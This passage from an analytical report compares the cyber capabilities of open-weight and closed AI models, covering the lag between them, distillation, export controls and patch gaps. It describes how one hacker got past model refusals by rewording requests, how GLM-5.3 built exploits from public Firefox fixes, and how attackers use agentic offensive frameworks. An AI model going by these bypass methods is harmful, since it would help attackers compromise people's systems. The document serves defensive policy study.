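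| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | UK AISI / CAISI, The Last Ones | About Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 months |
| GLM-5.3 (by September 2026) | Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | AISI, new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4.5 months |

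Much of the difference between the last two rows probably comes from what the tests measure. Epoch AI's index gives a lot of weight to exploit-building, where open-weight models have been weakest, while AISI's ranges test whether a model can move through a network. The two rows also describe different models from different companies, so Kimi's shorter lag doesn't mean open-weight models as a group caught up by two months.

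Estimates of the lag also depend on which dates are compared. Mantell and Stewart compare the best open-weight model available in October with closed models from six to seven months before, while AISI measures the time between releases. GLM-5.3 was already out by 29 September, so counting from its release would shorten Epoch AI's figure by at least a couple of weeks.

AISI's choice of Mythos 5 as the comparison may understate Kimi's lag. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber tests, so Mythos Preview might have done about as well on the Doing Life networks. If so, Kimi was 6.5 months behind when Moonshot launched it, not 4.5. Testing Mythos Preview on the same networks would show which figure is right.

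Both figures fall within AISI's July estimate. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while open-weight models had become more capable, which is a reasonable reading of the table. The lag fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but the later results vary too much to show whether it is still falling.

### The shorter lag in general ability

Open-weight models are closer to the leading models in general ability than in cybersecurity. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months on Epoch AI's general index between January and late May. Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months the previous October. AISI's figure for the cybersecurity lag over much of 2025 was at least twice that.

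Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag was shorter still. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December, 29 days later, Fable 5.1 had been out for 93 days. Measured to the date its weights were published, Kimi was about two months behind in general ability and almost five months behind Mythos 5's level in cybersecurity.

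Part of that difference arises because Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, which excludes the Mythos models, whereas AISI compares Kimi with one of them. AISI's tests also don't rule out that Kimi equals some closed model newer than Mythos 5. Kimi's results against GPT-6 Astra are harder to explain. Willison reports that Kimi scored 55 and Astra 53 on another Artificial Analysis index, but on Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Kimi in none.

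K3 was similarly uneven. By Raschka's count it was 95 days behind in general ability, but it could not finish any exploits in the joint test. The Decoder raises the possibility that this is because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers about other subjects. General rankings will therefore tend to give too early a date for when an open-weight model caught up at hacking.

The comparison is also the best available guide to open-weight models from outside China, because the AISI, Epoch AI and Irregular results above cover only Chinese models. The strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were released on 1 December. Raschka found that on that date it was 175 days behind, level with Claude Fable 5 and about three months behind Kimi. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, but Kimi's results are a reason not to assume that Ergo can attack networks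 as well as Mythos 5 can.

A year earlier, American and Chinese open-weight models were closer in cybersecurity. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was three months older than Kimi K2 Thinking, beat it on Cybench but lost to it on CVE-Bench. American companies have not always trailed in general ability either. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, it was only 71 days behind the best closed model.

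### The forecast for open weights

A downloadable model from another company counts towards Graham's forecast, whose window runs from October 2026 to October 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro's timing depends on which two dates are compared:

| Counting from | To launch on Moonshot's service (23 October) | To publication of the weights (4 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 6.5 months | 6.9 months |
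| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | 4.5 months | 4.9 months |

Graham's forecast was about Mythos Preview, so the open-weight figure to compare it with is 6.9 months, which is four weeks after the start of his range. For attacks on networks, his range was right even for open-weight models, though its later end now looks much too cautious.

This also supports the forecast if Graham meant that several companies would catch up. On this evidence, Moonshot matched Mythos Preview 16 days after the window opened, becoming the second company to do so, after OpenAI. If a match requires all of Mythos Preview's main skills, no second company has achieved it yet.

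Stamos's estimate that open-weight models would catch up "in bug finding" in about six months is harder to judge. Little more than two months after he spoke, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best publicly available models in April, on AISI's short tasks. Those tasks test several skills besides finding flaws. If he meant catching up with Mythos Preview, neither AISI's ranges nor Epoch AI's index isolates bug finding well enough to tell whether he was right.

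Kimi's timing fits the earlier of the two forecasts based on past lags (August to November 2026), not the later one (March to June 2027). At least on networks, Moonshot took no longer to match an exceptional jump than open-weight developers had taken to match ordinary progress.

Exploit-building is the largest gap in this evidence. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's ability to develop exploits a "step-change" and one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it. They were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into working parts of an exploit and then combine those parts into a complete attack.

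A model can do well on the Doing Life networks without that ability because the designers planted a path for it to find. Zero Energy has no such path, and Kimi failed there. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights, so it would be surprising if Kimi matched Mythos Preview at that skill.

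Other open-weight models have some of this ability. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is much better than K3 did in July, when it failed to finish any exploit. But a published fix reveals where the flaw is, and six releases are too few to compare with the 181 Firefox exploits Mythos Preview produced in Anthropic's experiment. GLM-5.3 also scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, which suggests that it had not fully caught up.

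The forecast is therefore correct for attacks on lightly defended networks and undecided for exploit-building, where the period Graham gave runs until October 2027. Running K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench under the settings CAISI used for Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2%, would provide strong evidence on exploit-building.

Closed models have meanwhile improved. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's leading closed models in 2027. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April, and so be able to solve Zero Energy.

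## What speeds up or slows down catching up

Better general training and what followers can learn about the leaders' models help them catch up faster, while a shortage of chips slows them down. The net effect is a lag of four to seven months. Because these causes also affect one another, any estimate of how many months one of them adds or removes is rough.

### General progress

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to better coding, reasoning and autonomy. The best evidence that a follower can gain the ability in the same way comes from Moonshot AI. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches an existing model to do tasks well. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, across hundreds of kinds of work. It reports that the model got steadily better at finding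 and exploiting flaws as this training increased.

However, Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material in its general data and to security tasks among its reinforcement learning exercises, so the training wasn't purely general. When it filtered out both, the model still kept most of its score on an exploit-building test. Most of that score therefore seems to come from general skill, together with whatever the filter missed.

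General progress doesn't explain the whole lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%, yet only Astra could break into AISI's Zero Energy network. Kimi's lag was also longer in attacking networks than in general ability. How analysts calculated the two lags explains only some of that difference, so the rest must have a cause more specific to cybersecurity.

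### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A lab that is behind might send a leading model 100,000 programming tasks, keep the answers that work, and train its own model to produce similar ones. It can also use the leading model to write new exercises or to grade the attempts of the model being trained. This saves the lab a lot of trial and error.

A follower that uses distillation doesn't get the leader's parameters or training methods, and it learns little about subjects on which the leading model refuses to help. It mostly learns to do what the leading model can already do, so distillation can shorten a lag but is unlikely to put a follower ahead.

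In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
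| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Cybersecurity isn't on the list. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It identified the developers from internet addresses and request details, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

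TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three accused labs had responded publicly when it was published. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to members of the US Congress the same month. Anthropic's detailed account gives totals and descriptions but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

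The dates suggest that Fable 5 contributed only a little to K3. Because of the June export-control order, the model had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3. MiniMax's quick change of target shows that a developer could collect data in that time, but Moonshot could have used that data only in the last stage of K3's training. Older Claude models could have contributed much more.

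Anthropic says the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted, but it doesn't estimate how many months they saved. The number of exchanges each developer collected is a poor guide to how much they helped. MiniMax collected almost four times as many as Moonshot, yet Moonshot produced the model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. DeepSeek collected by far the fewest, but its V4-Pro still placed between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks.

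Distillation might also explain why K3 was much weaker at building exploits than at other work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so those answers would contain few good examples of exploits. UK AISI / CAISI tested the American models with system-level safeguards off, so the results include abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed through the public service.

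This hypothesis is plausible but unproven. It assumes that Moonshot distilled Claude on a scale that mattered. GLM-5.2 also failed to finish any exploits in the same assessment, and its developer, Z.ai, was not among the three companies Anthropic accused. Both models may have failed simply because building exploits is hard.

If the hypothesis is right, K3's weakness didn't last long. About three months later, an unfiltered build of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% of the exploit-building tasks in Moonshot's own test. Those tasks were different from the ones K3 failed, and K3.1 Pro got a hint for each. But the result suggests a developer can make up for missing examples with its own training.

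### Computing power and export controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. A developer with fewer chips can do less reinforcement learning and run fewer experiments. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* said the controls had constrained Chinese labs' computing capacity, and that "they talk about it all the time".

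Even a modest shortage of computing power could explain the whole lag. If a model's ability depended only on the computing power used to train it, and the leaders tripled that power every year, a follower with half as much would be about 7.6 months behind (log 2 ÷ log 3 = 0.63 years).

Better methods can make up for missing chips. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reports that K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient at turning computing power into ability as Moonshot's previous generation. In the same example, a gain of that size would be worth ten months if the leaders made no progress. But they are improving their methods too, so the benefit to Moonshot must be smaller.

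A White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). If the official was right, better enforcement of the chip controls could make the lag longer than the one measured. If not, Moonshot did well with fewer or older chips. Either way, K3 doesn't show that chips are unimportant, since Moonshot used substantially more computing power to turn it into K3.1 Pro.

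Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips, so export controls slow a follower in two ways. The argument is reasonable, since training a model on the collected answers takes computing power, but Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported the controls.

Export controls could make Chinese models weaker but also make their developers more likely to let anyone download them. The expert in Scientific American said that limited computing power makes open release more attractive, because a company without enough hardware to serve every user can still gain influence when others run its model.

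### Published research, staff and stolen weights

Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and some of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Another developer can borrow these methods, or train K3 further instead of building a large model from scratch. This mainly helps weaker developers catch up with Moonshot. It does less to close the gap with the American leaders, because they can read the same report.

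Employees who change jobs can pass on knowledge that isn't in any paper or model output, such as which training methods failed. That could save a competitor months of work. This effect is very hard to measure because testing a finished model doesn't show where its developer learned to build it.

Stealing a leading model's weights would almost eliminate the thief's lag, because the thief would get all of the model's abilities, including those its developer blocks for customers. Theft is an unlikely explanation for K3's progress, since a copy of a Mythos model should have finished at least some of the 41 exploits on which K3 failed.

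### Agent software

Agent software is the program around a model that lets it run commands, keep notes, retry failed steps and divide work among copies of itself. Good agent software can make up for some of a weaker model's faults. For example, if a model tends to repeat passwords it has tried, the software can keep a list of them and add it to the model's input before every attempt.

Developers treat the agent software that runs a model as part of the test result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* names the program behind each of its coding scores, and on one test it uses the best score from any program for competitors' models. Moonshot AI ran most of its K3.1 Pro tests in Claude Code, which is made by Anthropic. Followers that can run their models in a leader's agent software don't need to build their own.

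GLM-5.2's lag was 2.4 months longer on AISI's simulated networks than on AISI's short tasks, which gives a rough idea of how much software could matter. Better software might close some of that gap, but not all of it if the model also lacked a necessary skill. Irregular found K3 better than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of an attack and recovering from failed approaches, so models are also learning to do this themselves.

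Agent software doesn't explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 performed so similarly in AISI's test, because AISI gave both the same tools.

### Moonshot's filtering

Moonshot deliberately weakened the hacking ability of the model it released. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training material and reinforcement learning exercises for K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

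It measured the effect by comparing the released model with a similar build trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with its protections switched on. Each model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to build a working exploit.

| Build of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Solved within three attempts | Not solved |
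|---|---|---|
| Without the data removal | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Released model | 81.0% | 19.0% |

The failure rate doubled, but the released model still solved four tasks in five and did better than K3.

CAISI's scale offers a very rough way to convert this into months. The difference in odds between the two builds equals about 140 points, or about 80 for a single attempt, assuming the three attempts were independent. The leading American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, the filtering set Kimi back by about one and a half to two and a half months. However, the pace comes from tests in several fields and may be wrong for exploit-building.

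Outside tests can't confirm that figure, because AISI tested only the released model. Even with filtering, Kimi did at least as well as Mythos 5 on networks with basic protections. Both models failed on Zero Energy, so Kimi's failure there isn't clear evidence that filtering weakened it. If Moonshot were willing to share the unfiltered build, AISI could run it on the same networks to see what difference filtering made.

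Someone who downloads the model could also retrain it on security data. This takes more work than getting around a refusal, because the model has to learn the ability. But they would start with a model that already solves most of Moonshot's tasks.

Moonshot AI justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's results are broadly consistent with this, because Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had been on sale since the summer. But the comparison leaves out safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers blocked most of the offensive work that Mythos 5 could do, while Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks. Kimi's release therefore expanded what an anonymous person can get a model to do, even though it may not have extended what the best model can do.

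When leading labs hold back models, the lag can shorten. If Anthropic postpones a model by six weeks and its competitors carry on as before, they have six more weeks to catch up before Anthropic's next release. But restricting a model gives rivals fewer outputs to train their own models on, so restraint could shorten or lengthen the lag overall.

### Limits on open release in China

The Chinese government has considered limits on open release but had not stopped Moonshot from releasing models openly by November. In July, officials talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, partly out of concern about American models such as Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba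 and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) adds that the limits could cover open models, but might apply only to future ones or never take effect.

About ten days after those reports, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise to keep releasing models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi next turned to security and control in the same speech, and concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control but hasn't decided how to balance them.

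On 16 October, two ministries published a more concrete proposal, a draft list of technologies whose export would be banned or restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 additions concern AI. According to AsiaOne, the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

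It is unclear whether a general model that happens to be good at finding flaws would count as such a tool. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 19 days after the draft appeared, while the rules were still open for comment. The filtering was probably not a response to the draft, since Moonshot announced the finished model only a week after the draft appeared.

### What policy can change

Governments can do little about general progress, because the same improvements that make a model better at hacking also make it better at ordinary programming. They can't recall published research or weights either. They have more influence over chips, the security of unreleased models and the rules for open release.

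Distillation is harder to control. Developers can check customers' identities and share warning signs with one another, as Anthropic says it is doing. But when Anthropic bans one fraudulent account, another replaces it. Stricter checks would also burden honest customers and couldn't remove what followers have already learned.

The best argument that the gap will widen is that the leaders now keep their strongest cyber abilities from the public. Followers will find those abilities harder to distil and, with fewer chips, more expensive to develop themselves. Open-weight models may also be weaker than their scores on familiar tests suggest. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark thinks they sometimes generalise less well than proprietary models, and suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to popular tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives his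 view some support. It puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, compared with an average of four months on its general index.

The argument that the gap will shrink is based on followers' progress so far. AISI's estimate of the lag fell between 2025 and July 2026, even though chip controls stayed in force. Moonshot then took only about three months to get from K3 to K3.1 Pro, mainly by training the same underlying model for longer. Moonshot held back some of the model's hacking ability, so a less cautious developer with the same resources could have gone further.

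The evidence for a shrinking gap is stronger for network attacks, where Kimi has caught up with a recent leader. The argument for a widening gap is more convincing for exploit-building, which leaders block and Moonshot has chosen to limit. A Chinese ban on open releases could matter more than either of these factors. The best new downloadable model would then probably come from an American company. The strongest American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi in general ability.

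## What a lead of a few months is worth to defenders

A developer that restricts a powerful model to trusted defenders gives them a head start until attackers can use an equally capable one. For open-weight models, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and Barry measured 6 to 7 months in October. A model can find flaws well within that time, but people take much longer to fix them.

### From finding a flaw to closing it

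Somebody has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, report it to the software's maintainers, write a fix, ship the fix in a new version and get users to install that version. Suppose a model finds a flaw on the first day of a six-month lead:

| Step | Time needed | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|
| Find | 1 day | 1 |
| Confirm | 30 days | 31 |
| Report | 1 day | 32 |
| Write and test a fix | 45 days | 77 |
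| Ship | 15 days | 92 |
| Install | 90 days | 182 |

These times are guesses, except the last, which is based on an October 2026 report in Infosecurity Magazine that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's. In this example, a typical user installs the fix on the day attackers get an equal model, and slower users install it too late. Installation takes up half the lead, so finding the flaw in an hour instead of a day would barely change the result.

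If the model finds thousands of flaws at once, human review becomes the bottleneck. Suppose it reports 10,000 possible flaws on the first day and reviewers can check 1,000 a month. A flaw has to pass review by about day 31 for its fix to reach users in time, so only the first 1,000 make it. Doubling the number of reviewers would raise that to 2,000. Automatic updates that cut installation to a week would instead raise it to about 3,700, because reviewers could keep going until day 114. A twelve-month lead would raise it to about 7,000. These figures assume that maintainers can fix whatever reaches them within 45 days, which is optimistic for a project run by a few volunteers.

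AI can also write fixes, but not yet reliably enough to do so without people. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six recent, complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the software behaved. Both models had low success rates, often fixing only some of the vulnerable code or passing the tests without removing the underlying mistake. They chose hard cases, so models probably do better on simple ones.

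### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November, almost seven months after the launch of Project Glasswing, the models had produced 37,966 candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws counted before review. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step".

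The queue is also growing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026) reports just over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Roughly a month later, Anthropic had almost 9,000 more candidates but only about 400 more reviews.

Anthropic has started to bypass this bottleneck by sending some findings straight to maintainers, including those who asked to receive everything. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by November, 3,225 went out this way. Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to check them themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, Stenberg found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. The other nine were still awaiting a decision.

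The harshest review of the project came from the security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the flaws Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but had no recorded fix, and 193 had not yet been sent.

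Anthropic's dashboard gives a much higher number of fixes, 629. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noticed such a mismatch in September, and Openwall (2026) preserved the dashboard's figures from May:

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers (dashboard) | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched (dashboard) | 97 | 421 | 629 |
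| Flaws marked fixed (ledger) | – | 202 | 217 |

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic reveals a flaw's details in the ledger only after the disclosure window closes, the period it gives maintainers to deal with the problem privately. The ledger therefore probably leaves out many flaws that maintainers have already patched. This suggests a more ordinary explanation than Garrity's suspicion that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly.

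VulnCheck claims that fixes have stalled, but while Anthropic's ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, the dashboard gained 208. VulnCheck also seems to have misread the rise in duplicates, from 2 to about 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. In the ledger, a duplicate is a flaw that Anthropic's own models had found twice.

VulnCheck's main criticism holds under either count, because even by Anthropic's figures maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws, leaving 4,458 unpatched. Maintainers patched about 100 a month between May and November, and at that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog. The real backlog may be smaller, since some of the reports are false alarms.

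Many of the flaws are also less serious than Anthropic's models rated them. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and questioned whether the flaws were useful to attackers. They may not be, but a project that fixed dangerous flaws before attackers learned of them would produce the same low number.

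As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, none of these counts include what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Those results look better. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had helped Mozilla identify 271 vulnerabilities in time for Firefox 150, released two weeks after the project launched. Anthropic wrote in its first update on the project that Palo Alto Networks had included more than five times as many patches as usual in a release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

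Mozilla and Oracle have engineers who can check a report, change the code and ship a new version without waiting for anyone else. Firefox also normally updates itself. A volunteer project may have only one person to fix bugs, and its code may be built into other companies' products, which need their own updates.

### How a fix can help an attacker

An attacker can learn where a flaw is by comparing a program's code before and after the fix, which is much easier than searching the whole program. In open-source projects, the fixed code is often public before users can install it, an interval security specialists call the patch gap. To make its security fixes less conspicuous, Mozilla describes them as routine improvements, but anyone can still read the changed code.

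*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could exploit the patch gap without expert help. The researchers used six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, they gave the model only what was public on the release date. It also had a few simple tools, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026). The researchers told the model to look for fixes that were not yet in the released version, then let it work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

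Lee reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped it, but the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

The $1,000 leaves out most of the experiment's cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment, so a criminal's first exploit could cost far more than later ones. For the most recent versions of Firefox, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing, though the researchers don't think this proves Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open-weight models.

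These results suggest that late fixes are now more dangerous. While only trusted defenders had a model that could do this work, a published fix was useful mainly to skilled attackers. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, every fix that becomes public before it reaches users gives many more people a chance to exploit the flaw. Thousands of the flaws Anthropic has reported will be fixed in this more dangerous period, if at all. Maintainers still have to fix them, because attackers with a good enough model could find the flaws anyway.

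Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If Mozilla published a fix one day after a weekly release, users would wait six days for it, while GLM-5.3 needed two days at most. Keeping source code secret helps only partly, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what changed in Windows from the compiled programs.

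Real attackers can be just as quick. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in the Ivanti Sentry product that attackers exploited within 24 hours of the publication of a demonstration.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that as late as 3 November, British officials had seen record numbers of fixes but no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The two statements are compatible because the first concerned attacks on the newly found flaws, while the second covered any attack that used AI.

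Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model run a break-in step by step. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security tests. The most prominent at the time was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

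The NCSC blamed the rise largely on easy access to these frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models without the developer's permission. The NCSC didn't say how many attacks used each kind of model, so its report doesn't show how much of the rise would have happened without open-weight models.

Ordinary customers can misuse closed models too. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) describes a hacker with little skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker said the work was an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got around every refusal by rewording the request.

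The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were novel, and that the frameworks' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The AI mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. For example, it could take minutes to find a forgotten access key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were noisy, which made them easy to detect, and good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

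This evidence suggests that the lead on Mythos Preview did little to prevent the autumn attacks. Glasswing mostly searched for unknown flaws in software, and a new version of Firefox doesn't secure an exposed password or a server that its owner never updated. Attackers don't need a model as good as Mythos Preview to exploit those weaknesses.

More advanced attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. Sophos notes that AI often leaves no visible trace in an attack and that the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can prove. An attacker with a zero-day might avoid the noisy methods that the NCSC found easy to detect.

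For now, defenders have more trouble using AI than attackers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expected attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake on someone else's network, but a mistake by a defender's agent could shut down a hospital's own computers.

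### Whether restricting access was worthwhile

Anthropic argues that the restriction gave defenders time they needed. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted defenders used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. On 29 September they acknowledged that such models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. By that account, the lead lasted four to five months from the public announcement. Many partners had a slightly longer lead because Anthropic had given them access several weeks before the announcement.

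Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, argued in June that open-weight models had already made the dispute pointless. He pointed out that ordinary hacking no longer needed the best models, and that safeguards can't distinguish a criminal from a legitimate tester without information about the user's intent. He called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Instead, he wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, mainly by improving the security of government and private systems.

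The autumn attacks support Uren's claim about ordinary hacking. But he was too quick to call the whole debate moot, because in June no open-weight model had shown that it could build exploits the way Mythos Preview could. Uren himself wrote that attackers couldn't simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign. His desktop model is still some way off, since Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 20 data-centre chips. Better security also takes time to put in place, so even someone who accepts his advice has a reason to want a delay.

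The delay helped companies such as Mozilla, which could ship fixes for hundreds of flaws within weeks, but it was too short for most of the open-source projects on Anthropic's list. It also hurt some defenders outside the programme, who could not use the model to check their own systems during those months.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

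A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, which people called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October 2026, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

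GLM-5.3 is an imperfect guide to what an April leak would have done, because Glasswing's partners had already spent months fixing their products when Z.ai released it. In April, attackers with Mythos Preview would have faced a version of Firefox that still had the 271 flaws Mozilla was about to fix. A quiet first month after GLM-5.3's release could mean the danger was never great, or that the fixes had removed some of it.
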